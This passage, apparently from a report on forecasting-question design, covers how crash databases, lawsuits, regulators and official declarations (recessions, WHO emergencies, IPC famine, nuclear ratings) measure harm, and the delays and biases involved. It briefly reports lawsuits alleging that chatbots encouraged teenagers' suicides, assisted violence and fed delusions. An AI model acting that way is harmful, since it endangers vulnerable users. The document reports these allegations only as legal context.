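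The argument can also fail when every company's reporting rate is constant. Suppose manufacturer A detects and reports 90% of its crashes, manufacturer B detects and reports only 10%, and drivers switch from A's cars to B's.

| | Real crashes, year 1 | Reported | Real crashes, year 2 | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer A | 100 | 90 | 50 | 45 |
| Manufacturer B | 100 | 10 | 250 | 25 |
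| Total | 200 | 100 | 300 | 70 |

Reported crashes can fall by 30% while real crashes rise by 50%. Tesla accounts for 85% of Level 2 reports, so the US total is vulnerable to this kind of shift. A count of AI incidents would also be vulnerable, because only a few companies train frontier models and some probably monitor them more closely than others.

Late reports also create a false trend. In the spring of 2028, a database would have had more than a year to collect late reports about 2026 but only a few months for 2027, so 2027 would look safer than it was. Forecasters can correct for this by comparing totals counted the same number of months after each year ended.

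The hardest case is when harm itself changes reporting. After a widely publicized disaster, companies may search their logs more thoroughly and report doubtful cases, and legislators may widen the definition. Real incidents and the share reported would then rise together, and the count would exaggerate the increase.

Under-reporting can also produce the wrong answer to a question about a fixed number, even if the bias is stable. If only 9% of incidents are counted, "Will there be more than 50 incidents?" could resolve No in a year with 500.

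### Asking about the count itself

A question that relies on one of these databases should state in its title that it is about reports. "How many people will driver-assistance systems kill in 2027?" promises something that NHTSA's file can't deliver, because the file leaves out crashes that manufacturers never heard about and includes crashes that the system didn't cause. A better version is:

"How many different crashes from 2027 will NHTSA's Level 2 incident file list with a death as the highest alleged severity, when downloaded on 31 March 2028?"

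The criteria should require the resolver to use the latest version of each report and to count reports with the same incident number as one crash. NHTSA assigns these numbers to help users match reports, but it warns that they may be missing or wrong when a report lacks details such as the vehicle's identification number. The criteria therefore need a fallback, such as counting any report without an incident number as a separate crash.

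The download date also matters because the order lasts only three years from 24 April 2025. It will expire in April 2028 unless NHTSA extends it or replaces it with a permanent regulation. As of May 2026, the agency was planning such a regulation. A question about crashes in 2029 should specify how it resolves if companies no longer have to report. If NHTSA only changes the reporting criteria, the question can still resolve to whatever the file lists, provided its background text warns forecasters that the criteria may change.

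Forecasters should also take their base rate from the file itself. NTSB's figures imply about 2,870 Level 2 incidents in four and a half years, or roughly 640 a year. NHTSA expects 3,704 reports a year, which it says is consistent with what it has received under the new rules. Growth in the number of cars and repeated reports about the same crash may explain part of the difference, but a forecaster who used the wrong figure could be off by a factor of almost six.

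The equivalent question for California is "How many critical safety incidents will Cal OES report having reviewed in its second annual summary?" Working out how many incidents actually happened requires a separate estimate of the share that reaches the summary. If that share is between 5% and 20%, a published total of nine would suggest 45 to 180 incidents.

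## Lawsuits and enforcement actions as late evidence of AI harm

When a company doesn't report a harm, the victims or the state can still sue over it. A court can make the company hand over its records and answer questions under oath, which no forecasting platform can do. A question writer might therefore require a court or regulator to find that an AI system caused the harm. Careful people would usually agree on whether such a finding exists, but it may arrive years after the question closes, if it arrives at all.

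### Four cases and their delays

| Case | Harm | Official step | Delay | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Tempe | 18 March 2018 | Preliminary report, May 2018 | 2 months | Closed |
| | | Probable cause, 19 November 2019 | 1 year 8 months | |
| | | Operator's guilty plea, 28 July 2023 | 5 years 4 months | |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | 25 April 2019 | Jury verdict, August 2025 | 6 years 3 months | On appeal |
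| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | February 2024 | Settlement without a finding, January 2026 | 1 year 11 months | Dismissed |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | April 2025 | None | 1 year 8 months so far | Grouped with similar cases |

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car's automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the human operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who was looking down. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* identifies Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

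Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment almost three years later and received three years' probation. Newsday (2023) reported that prosecutors had declined to charge Uber.

The *Benavides* case took even longer. George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he bent to look for his phone and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. He hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. Jurors found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

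The other two cases concern chatbots. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. She sued that October, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged him. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*.

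The Raines' suit against OpenAI has not reached a verdict. In February 2026 a judge ordered that it be coordinated with 11 other suits against the company, which OpenAI had supported and the Raines had opposed, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The order paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took charge. By December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

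Litigation over social media gives a rough idea of how long such a group of cases can take. Courts consolidated the federal cases in 2022, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that the first verdicts for young plaintiffs came from state courts in March 2026. At a similar pace, the first verdict in the ChatGPT cases would come in 2029 or early 2030.

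Four well-known cases can't give a reliable average. Averaging only the finished cases would also understate the delay, because the slowest ones are still open.

### What each legal step establishes

A complaint shows that a plaintiff was willing to make allegations in court, but nobody has tested the evidence yet.

Defendants often ask the judge to dismiss the case. The judge then generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. One woman's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI wants the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. If the judge refuses, headlines may suggest that the court has accepted the woman's account,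 although the judge has only assumed it is true. The judge could also rule that OpenAI had no duty and dismiss the case without deciding whether ChatGPT encouraged the gunman.

Families are suing OpenAI in San Francisco over deaths they link to ChatGPT. Focal News reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, which would mean product liability law doesn't cover it. If the court agrees, many of the claims would fail without a decision on whether the chatbot contributed to the deaths.

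Settlements usually end a case without a finding. Garcia's settlement with Character.AI, its founders and Google went to the court on 7 January 2026, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases. The judge dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). A company that pays to end a lawsuit normally admits nothing, although a settlement can include an admission, as Cruise's agreement with prosecutors did.

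Settlements also affect which harms produce a finding. A company has most reason to settle the claims it expects to lose, so strong evidence against it can make a verdict less likely. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement before the *Benavides* trial. If Tesla had accepted, a question about whether a jury would hold it responsible for the crash would have resolved No, despite the same crash and evidence.

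At a civil trial, the jury normally decides whether the plaintiff's account is more likely than not to be true. Jurors may also divide responsibility, which can make it unclear how to resolve a question that asks whether AI "caused" a death. After *Benavides*, a resolver could answer Yes because the jury found Tesla partly responsible, or No because the jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility elsewhere or because it assessed the company's share and not the software's.

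At a criminal trial, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but a guilty plea avoids the trial. A defendant can also plead guilty to a different offense from the one first charged. Vasquez was charged with causing a death but pleaded guilty to endangerment, which means putting someone at risk. Her conviction is therefore poor evidence of what killed Herzberg, and it concerns her conduct rather than the car's performance.

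An appeal can undo a verdict, so a forecasting question needs to specify whether the first verdict is enough or whether it must survive every appeal. The trial judge upheld the verdict against Tesla in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which wants it overturned, lists the appeal as pending. In July, Florida's attorney general asked the appeals court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial, or at least to reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Reducing the punitive damages would leave the finding against Tesla intact, but judgment for Tesla would erase it, and a new trial could delay a replacement for years. Accepting the first verdict therefore risks a false Yes, while waiting for the last appeal adds to a delay that has already passed seven years in this case.

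### Subpoenas and consent orders

Regulators can act sooner than juries, but their early steps establish little. The FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Agencies use subpoenas to obtain documents or testimony, so a subpoena shows what officials are investigating but not what they will conclude. They may close the investigation without publishing a conclusion. California's subpoena to OpenAI led to a lawsuit within two months, but that lawsuit consists of allegations.

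The FTC can bring a case when it has "reason to believe" that a company broke the law, a lower standard than a civil jury applies. The company may then agree to a consent order, which sets rules for its future conduct. The agency publishes its accusations alongside the order, and companies usually accept the terms without admitting the accusations. A resolver who reads "FTC order against OpenAI" could easily mistake those accusations for findings.

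The subject of the order also matters, because in a consumer protection case the FTC could show that a company misled customers about its safety measures without showing that its model hurt anyone. As with the European Commission's inquiries, a question about FTC action should specify which formal step counts, and its title should not imply that the question is about harm.

### Nine states against OpenAI

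On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful. Their examples include chatbots that assisted with violence or suicide, gave dangerous medical advice, or encouraged delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents, which is closer to the dangers that SB 53 addresses.

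Suppose someone had opened a forecasting question the next day on whether a court would find, by the end of 2029, that ChatGPT had caused a death. A state could win its claims about deception or children's data and the question could still resolve No. Iowa could win its claim about agents without proving that they had injured anyone. The suits are better evidence on whether a court will find that OpenAI broke a consumer protection law.

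With nine courts involved, a question also has nine chances to resolve Yes. If each court had a 10% chance of ruling against OpenAI by the deadline, the chance of at least one such ruling would be about 61% if the outcomes were independent. The cases are linked, however, because the states rely on similar claims and one settlement could end all nine. The true figure would be between 10% and 61%, and a forecaster would have to judge how closely the cases are linked. Courts could also disagree, so the criteria should state whether one ruling against OpenAI is enough if another court rejects the same claim.

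### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A defendant can run out of money before a court makes a finding. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Under US law, a bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. People with claims then compete for a share of its assets, and a payment plan can pay them from a common fund without a trial.

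Governments can generally continue suits that enforce public safety or consumer protection laws despite the pause, although collecting money is harder. The pause also doesn't normally protect other defendants, such as Google in Garcia's case, unless the bankruptcy court extends it. A bankruptcy filing by Character.AI would therefore lower the chance of a Yes more for a question that requires a finding against Character.AI than for one that accepts a finding against any company involved in the same death.

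If an AI company's bankruptcy ends a case that a forecasting question depends on, the right forecast can fall sharply although the danger has not changed, as with Newsom's veto of SB 1047. The harm that forecasters were asked about might even cause the bankruptcy, since claims from a real catastrophe could easily exceed a small developer's assets. A question that requires a court finding should therefore accept other official findings as well, or let the platform annul the question if a bankruptcy ends the relevant case.

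### How many findings arrive within three years?

Suppose 30% of the harms caused by AI ever lead to an official finding, and half of those findings arrive within four years of the harm. Suppose also that a forecasting question stays open for three years and resolves Yes only if a finding arrives before it closes.

Even if a harm occurs on the first day, only three years remain for a finding, which is less than the median delay. At most half of the eventual findings can arrive in time, so no more than 15% of harms can resolve the question Yes, however the delays are distributed.

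A more precise answer requires an assumption about that pattern. A simple one is that each outstanding finding is equally likely to arrive in any given month, however long it has already taken. The share of eventual findings that arrive within *s* years is then

F(*s*) = 1 − 2^(−*s*/4).

| When the harm occurs | Time left | Eventual findings that arrive in time | All harms with a finding in time |
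|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 3 years | 41% | 12% |
| End of year 1 | 2 years | 29% | 9% |
| End of year 2 | 1 year | 16% | 5% |
| Last day | None | 0% | 0% |
| Average, if harms are spread evenly | | 22% | 7% |

The question would therefore resolve Yes for about 7% of the harms. If there is a 10% chance of exactly one such harm during the three years, and no chance of a false Yes, the right forecast is about 0.7%.

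The assumption is also generous, because it allows for some findings within weeks. If every finding takes at least a year and the median stays at four years, the average falls from 7% to 4%.

A disaster would probably attract far more investigators than the death of one chatbot user, so the 30% is probably too low. But even if 90% of disasters led to a finding, with a median delay of two years, only about 34% would produce one before a three-year question closed. Faster and more thorough investigations would help a great deal, but the question would still wrongly resolve No after most disasters.

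### Waiting longer, counting lawsuits or accepting less proof

The simplest remedy is to keep the deadline for the harm and set a later one for the finding. For example, a question could ask about harms that occur before the end of 2029 and accept findings until the end of 2032. The table again uses the original assumptions of 30% and four years. For lawsuits, it uses a 60% chance that a harm leads to one and a median delay of eight months.

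| What the question requires | Share of harms that resolve it Yes |
|---|---|
| A finding before the three-year question closes | 7% |
| A finding up to 3 years after that | 16% |
| A finding up to 10 years after that | 26% |
| A lawsuit before the question closes | 42% |

Waiting can never raise the share above 30%, because the other harms never lead to a finding. It also means forecasters might not learn their scores until 13 years after their first forecasts. Waiting three extra years seems a reasonable compromise, because it more than doubles the share, while the next seven years add only ten percentage points.

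Lawsuits appear much sooner. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, and his family's lawyers sued OpenAI in October. Garcia sued about eight months after her son's death, and the Raines after about four. But a forecasting question that counts lawsuits measures accusations, and filing a suit depends more on finding a willing lawyer than on having strong evidence. The number of suits may rise because lawyers are looking for clients or because a verdict elsewhere encourages families to come forward.

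Even the number of suits can be uncertain. Bernard and Hendrix count four that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed against OpenAI on behalf of individuals in mid-October. A press release from Tech Justice Law (2026) announces three, omitting James Gates's. Two of the three involve plaintiffs who say ChatGPT made them psychotic but who survived, so a resolver who used the number of suits as the number of deaths would also be wrong. A question about lawsuits is much more useful for predicting companies' legal costs than for learning how dangerous chatbots are.

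The third remedy is to accept less proof. Civil juries need only find a claim more likely than not. Their verdicts are slow mostly because the parties must exchange records, argue over the law and wait for a trial, not because of the standard of proof. A forecasting platform's panel could apply the same standard to public evidence within weeks of the question's deadline.

The panel would have to decide without the records and cross-examination that make a verdict worth waiting for. In a chatbot case, it might have only the passages of the conversation that the family's lawyers chose to quote. The timing of a death could also be a coincidence. According to JURIST, OpenAI revealed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million people discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week. Among that many people, some would die soon after such a conversation even if it had no effect on them. A panel that treated the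 timing as proof would therefore wrongly resolve some questions as Yes.

A question that doesn't ask about cause can be resolved with less proof. NTSB's preliminary report on the fatal Tempe crash, released about two months after the death, gave no probable cause but confirmed that the car was in computer control mode when it hit the pedestrian (METRO Magazine's *NTSB releases preliminary report on fatal Uber self-driving car crash* (2018)). A question about whether a car under computer control would kill a pedestrian could have resolved Yes in May 2018. If the question had required a court to hold the software responsible, it would have stayed open through the guilty plea five years later and still had no basis for a Yes.

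## Official declarations of recession, terrorism, epidemics, famine and nuclear accidents

Courts are slow partly because they have to decide who was responsible for a harm. Other official bodies have the narrower job of announcing that a certain kind of event has happened, such as a recession, terrorist attack, epidemic, famine or nuclear accident. Forecasters already use some of these announcements to resolve questions. The history of such announcements shows what could go wrong if a question depended on someone declaring an AI catastrophe.

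### Recessions

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, dates US recessions. The Commerce Department began printing NBER's dates in 1961 without endorsing them, and the government publishes no alternative, according to the bureau's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*. An NBER committee looks for a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. It has no fixed formula, and an extreme result on one criterion can partly offset a weak one on another. The downturn of early 2020 lasted only two months, but the committee counted it as a recession because it was so deep and widespread.

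NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* explains that the committee waits until it has enough data to avoid major revisions. The table gives its delays since 1980, counted from the last month before each recession and from the last month of the recession.

| Recession | Delay in announcing the start | Delay in announcing the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 5 months | 12 months |
| 1981–82 | 6 months | 8 months |
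| 1990–91 | 9 months | 21 months |
| 2001 | 8 months | 20 months |
| 2007–09 | 12 months | 15 months |
| 2020 | 4 months | 15 months |
| Average | 7.3 months | 15.2 months |

In 1991 and 2020, the recession had already ended when NBER announced that it had begun. But NBER hasn't changed an announced date since it created its recession-dating committee in 1978, so if a question's deadline allows time for the committee's announcement, its resolution is unlikely to need correcting.

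*Did the US officially enter a recession in 2022?*, a question on the play-money site Manifold, gave NBER until the end of 2023 to announce that a recession had begun in 2022. NBER has never taken more than 12 months to announce a start, so the deadline was just long enough even for a recession that followed a December peak. The question resolved No. Metaculus' *Will the US enter a recession before the following dates?* (2022) closed to forecasts at the end of 2024, with resolution scheduled for January 2027.

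Many question writers prefer a faster rule that defines a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP). NBER rejects this rule, partly because it ignores other indicators and the depth of the decline. The 2001 recession did not include two such quarters. In 2022 the rule was met without a recession. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the federal agency that estimates GDP, reported declines in the first two quarters, while employment and industrial production kept growing, according to Frankel's *BEA revision confirms no recession in 2022*. In September 2024 the agency revised the second quarter to annualized growth of 0.3%, as Axios' *About that 2022 "technical recession"* (2024) reported.

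| Rule for a recession | Outcome for 2022 |
|---|---|
| One quarter of falling GDP, on the first estimate | Yes, in April 2022 |
| Two quarters of falling GDP, on the latest estimates at the time | Yes, in July 2022 |
| Two quarters of falling GDP, on the figures as revised in 2024 | No |
| NBER announcement by the end of 2023 | No |

The one-quarter rule comes from a Polymarket question preserved in Orrery's *Will the next recession in the US happen by Q1 2022?*. The question resolved Yes, although almost nobody defines a recession that way and the NBER never declared a recession.

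Kalshi's standard recession contract uses the two-quarter definition of recession. The title of its terms, *NBERRECSS*, begins with NBER's initials, but only BEA data determine the outcome. The contract ignores revisions made after it expires. This lets Kalshi pay traders promptly and keeps the result final, but the contract can also pay out on a recession that no longer appears in the revised data.

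According to Orrery's *US recession in 2025?*, Polymarket's recession question would resolve Yes if either NBER announced by 31 December 2025 that a US recession had occurred that year, or US GDP fell for two consecutive quarters between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Neither happened, and the question resolved No.

The deadline weakened the NBER criterion, although accepting either criterion seems safer than relying on one. If a recession was equally likely to begin in any month of 2025, and NBER's delay matched one of its past six, the announcement would have come in time in only about 47% of cases. A recession that began in October could have qualified through NBER only if the committee had announced it faster than ever before.

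This may also explain why Polymarket and Kalshi gave very similar odds in April 2025 despite their different rules. Econbrowser's *"Recession" Odds* (2025) noted the similarity and questioned whether traders understood the distinction. Polymarket's odds should have been higher because its question had an extra way to resolve Yes. But suppose there was a 5% chance of a recession like 2001's, without two negative quarters. With a 47% chance of a timely announcement, the extra route would have added only about two percentage points, which a trader could easily ignore.

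Germany has no equivalent of the NBER, and economists and traders could disagree, from the same figures, about whether it had been in recession. German GDP fell while employment rose, so neither the German Council of Economic Experts nor two private organizations that date recessions declared one. Kalshi's two-quarter rule had nevertheless settled its German market by May 2026, according to Econbrowser's *Recession in Germany?* (2026).

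Even a question that relies entirely on NBER can be ambiguous. NBER dates the last peak to February 2020 in its monthly series but to the last quarter of 2019 in its quarterly series. According to the copy of Kalshi's rules in Solflare's *When will the next US recession start?*, Kalshi clarified that its market on that question would follow the quarterly date. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting platform, avoided a similar ambiguity over GDP by specifying in advance that it would use the first estimate for the last quarter of 2025 and the third estimate for every earlier quarter.

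### Terrorism

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, most US insurers stopped covering terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 brought them back by committing the federal government to share large losses, but only from attacks that the Secretary of the Treasury certifies. Under the current text, U.S. Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, the Secretary can certify only a violent or dangerous act that causes damage in the United States and aims to coerce the population or the government. The Secretary must consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security but can't delegate the decision, and courts can't review it.

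The Secretary also may not certify an attack unless it causes more than $5 million in property and casualty insurance losses. On 15 April 2013, two bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. The insured losses that counted came to $2.1 million, according to *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The act excludes health and life insurance, so much of the harm to people did not count. A bomb that destroyed an empty warehouse insured for $6 million would have met the threshold.

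Treasury looked into the bombing internally but never told the public. Insurers didn't know whether the attack had failed the test because of the amount of losses or because of doubts about the bombers' motives. Insurance Journal's *A Look Back at Boston Marathon Bombing Insurance Claims* (2023) reports that in September 2014, 17 months after the attack, a spokesperson said only that the Secretary "has not determined" that there had been an act of terrorism. That could mean the Secretary had decided against certification or had not decided at all. A question on whether Treasury would certify an attack in 2013 should have resolved No either way, but a question on whether it would *refuse* to certify the bombing would have had no clear answer.

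An attack that passes the $5 million threshold doesn't automatically get a decision. The rules set no deadline for the US Treasury Secretary to begin a review, and in 2015 Treasury rejected a "rigid" timeline because it wanted time to gather information. Britain's scheme gives its Treasury 21 days to decide once the administrator asks. GAO found that, as of April 2020, the US Treasury had never certified an attack.

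Certification also affects who gets paid, which gives officials a reason to avoid it. Standard business policies usually exclude certified acts of terrorism, so certifying the bombing could have led insurers to deny claims from businesses without terrorism coverage. A lawyer quoted in Risk & Insurance's *Boston Bombing* called the lack of certification "a win for policyholders", especially small businesses. But WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, reported that one business owner with terrorism coverage had a $9,000 claim denied because Treasury hadn't certified the attack.

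Under the current rules, the federal government pays nothing unless insured losses exceed $200 million. Certifying an attack that caused $20 million in losses would therefore cost taxpayers nothing, but it could leave some victims without a payout. The Secretary might decline to certify it out of concern for those victims, and a forecaster who read that refusal as a judgment that the attack was not terrorism would be mistaken.

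### Epidemics

The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" under a treaty, the International Health Regulations. The treaty defines this as an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases or deaths. A committee of experts advises WHO's Director-General, who makes the decision.

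The committee first met about mpox, then called monkeypox, on 23 June 2022. It advised by consensus that the outbreak was not an emergency, though some members had differing views. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, agreed with the advice, according to WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022). By then, 47 countries had reported 3,040 cases, Tedros said in a statement a month later (WHO, 2022).

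The committee met again on 21 July, when the outbreak had reached more than 70 countries, and failed to agree, with a narrow majority opposing a declaration. Tedros declared an emergency two days later. EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* (2022) reports that no Director-General had declared one without the committee's endorsement since the system was created in 2005.

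The treaty gave the decision to the Director-General alone, so the committee's vote was evidence about the outcome but could not settle it. A forecaster on 22 July could have correctly noted that no Director-General had ever made a declaration without the committee's recommendation, and that most of this committee was opposed, and still have made a badly wrong forecast. A question on whether *WHO* would make a declaration by the end of July would have resolved Yes, while one on whether the *committee* would recommend it would have resolved No.

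Neither question would have been hard to resolve, because WHO announced the decision at a press conference, using a formal term from a treaty. The announcement came about ten weeks after WHO had begun alerting governments to the outbreak in May. The number of declared emergencies is an imperfect measure of how dangerous epidemics have become, because it also depends on how cautious each Director-General is. A declaration can also prompt other governments to restrict trade and travel, so WHO has to weigh the harm that declaring an emergency might do.

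### Famine

UN agencies, governments and aid groups classify hunger using the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). Unlike NBER and WHO, the IPC has numeric thresholds. An area is in famine, the worst of five phases, when three conditions hold:

- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food
- at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished by weight and height, or at least 15% by the circumference of their upper arms
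- at least two people, or four children under five, per 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease

A local team analyzes the data, and an independent Famine Review Committee checks any finding of famine. On 22 August 2025, the IPC announced a famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. This was its sixth assessment of Gaza during the war, according to CSIS's *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine* (2025). In March 2024 it had warned that famine was "imminent", but more aid arrived from May. At the end of July 2025, the IPC issued an alert that Gaza City had passed the thresholds for food and malnutrition, but it did not make a formal finding of famine, as WBHM's *'Worst-case scenario of famine' unfolding in Gaza, warns U.N.-backed report* (2025) reported. A question on whether the IPC would formally find famine by 31 July would therefore have resolved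 No.

The IPC lacked only evidence about deaths. According to TRT World, Israel's offensive and its restrictions on access made data hard to collect, and the IPC inferred that mortality had probably reached the threshold. It classified the famine "with reasonable evidence", a formal label weaker than "solid evidence". A resolver who insisted on measured deaths could have rejected the finding, so a question needs to specify whether this label is enough.

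A lack of data prevented a finding in North Gaza. The local team judged that 40% of households there were in the worst category for food, twice the share a famine requires, according to the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025). But the team had too little evidence to classify malnutrition. World Food Program USA's *Famine Confirmed for First Time in Gaza* describes conditions in the north as probably as severe as in Gaza City, or worse. A question on whether the IPC would find famine in North Gaza by the end of August would have resolved No, quite likely wrongly. Surveying people gets harder as fighting worsens, so a system like this can fail to confirm the most severe cases.

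Israel's government disputes the finding. COGAT (the Israeli defense body that coordinates civilian matters in the Palestinian territories) and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) accuse the IPC of misusing the 15% arm-circumference threshold and making other methodological errors. The IPC rejected the criticism, as did Alex de Waal, who studies famine. He told the BBC that the thresholds had not changed and that the arm measurement was standard practice where full data were unavailable. He added that Israel had not allowed the data collection that would have produced better figures.

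This dispute wouldn't affect a question about what the IPC announced, but it would matter a great deal to one that copied the three thresholds and left the platform's staff to apply them. The staff would have to choose between two measures of malnutrition and estimate a death rate that the experts had only inferred.

### Nuclear accidents

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale has seven levels, from an "anomaly" at level 1 to a "major accident" at level 7. The International Atomic Energy Agency helped develop the scale, but the country where an accident happens normally decides the rating. For large releases, the level depends on how much radioactive material escapes, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below.

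An earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011. Japan's nuclear regulator rated the accident three times as it learned more.

| Date in 2011 | Japan's rating | Days after the tsunami |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Level 4 | 1 |
| 18 March | Level 5 | 7 |
| 12 April | Level 7 | 32 |

Most of the radioactive material released in the Fukushima accident had escaped by the end of March 2011. But a question on whether Japan would rate the accident at level 6 or higher by 31 March would have resolved No, because the regulator hadn't yet worked out how much had escaped. France's nuclear regulator described the accident as level 6 on 15 March, so a question that didn't specify whose rating counted could have resolved Yes two weeks before the deadline.

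The regulator had a reason to be slow, since it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a high rating reflected badly on both. Uncertainty was probably at least as important, because the reactors had no power, many instruments had failed, and nobody could inspect the damaged fuel.

The final rating was easier to agree on than the size of the release. In April 2011 one Japanese agency estimated the release at 370,000 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) and another at 630,000, 70% higher. Both estimates were well above the threshold for Level 7, which is several tens of thousands of terabecquerels. Wide bands make careful people more likely to agree even when the measurements are poor, although they would still disagree about an accident near the edge of a band.

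### How the five compare

| Declaration | Delay | Discretion | Incentive not to declare | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US recession (NBER) | 4 to 12 months for the start | Wide, with no formula | Weak, since no payment or duty depends on it | None since 1978 |
| Act of terrorism (US Treasury) | No deadline; never for Boston | None below $5 million, wide above it | Strong, since it changes who gets paid | The decision is final |
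| Health emergency (WHO) | About ten weeks for mpox | Wide | Moderate, because of trade and travel | WHO reviews and ends emergencies |
| Famine (IPC) | One week after the data period in Gaza, but much longer after the first warnings | Limited by thresholds, wider when data are missing | Strong for those who control access | New assessments can change the phase |
| Nuclear accident (national regulator) | 1 day for the first rating, 32 for the last | Limited by the scale | Strong for the country responsible | Level 4 to 5 to 7 |

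A numeric threshold reduces disputes over whether an event is severe enough, but it doesn't guarantee a prompt or accurate declaration. The terrorism threshold excluded one of the best-known attacks of the decade because it is a dollar amount, which was the wrong measure. NBER has no numeric threshold, but its decisions have held up better than the two-quarter rule did in 2022.

Incentives and access to evidence help to explain this. NBER's economists don't have to pay anyone when they declare a recession, and the statistics they use are public. Japan's regulator had to judge an accident in an industry it oversaw, and the IPC needed access to places controlled by one side in a war. An AI catastrophe would be more like Fukushima and Gaza than a recession, because much of the evidence would be in the developer's logs, and the developer might face lawsuits or lose its permission to operate.

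Revisions can correct early mistakes, so a question has to specify which version counts. Fukushima's first rating was prompt but wrong, and the correct one came a month later. The 2022 GDP figures took more than two years to correct. Resolving on the first estimate gives forecasters their scores sooner, and it works best when early estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. After a disaster they are often too low, because investigators haven't yet found all the damage, so using them would make questions resolve No too often.

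### What a declaration for AI would need

A body that declared AI catastrophes would need a duty to decide. Treasury could stay silent about Boston because nothing required it to announce a review or a refusal. Britain's 21-day limit would probably be too short for a complicated AI incident, but a fixed date for a provisional answer would let questions close on time. The body should be able to answer "not enough evidence" as well as yes or no. From the IPC's treatment of North Gaza, a question's resolver can at least see that the lack of a famine finding did not mean the area was safe, so a platform could annul the question.

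The body would also need legal power to obtain logs, model weights and test results without the developer's consent. Otherwise a developer could prevent a finding by withholding data or keeping poor records.

The threshold for a serious AI incident should measure the harm that people care about, so it should count deaths and serious injuries directly, not through insurance claims. Wide bands like those of the nuclear scale would help while the figures are uncertain. Researchers have proposed severity criteria for AI incidents, but someone needs the authority to apply them.

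The body could proceed as the NTSB did after the Tempe crash, first confirming the harm (for example, that an event had killed more than 50 people) and later deciding whether an AI system had materially contributed. A question could then resolve on either announcement, as long as its title made clear which one.

The hardest choice is how much should depend on the declaration. If it automatically forced a company to withdraw its model or pay compensation, officials would face the same kind of pressure as Treasury, and might hesitate in the borderline cases where a forecaster most needs an answer. A declaration with no consequences, like NBER's, would be easier to make honestly, but legislators have less reason to fund one.

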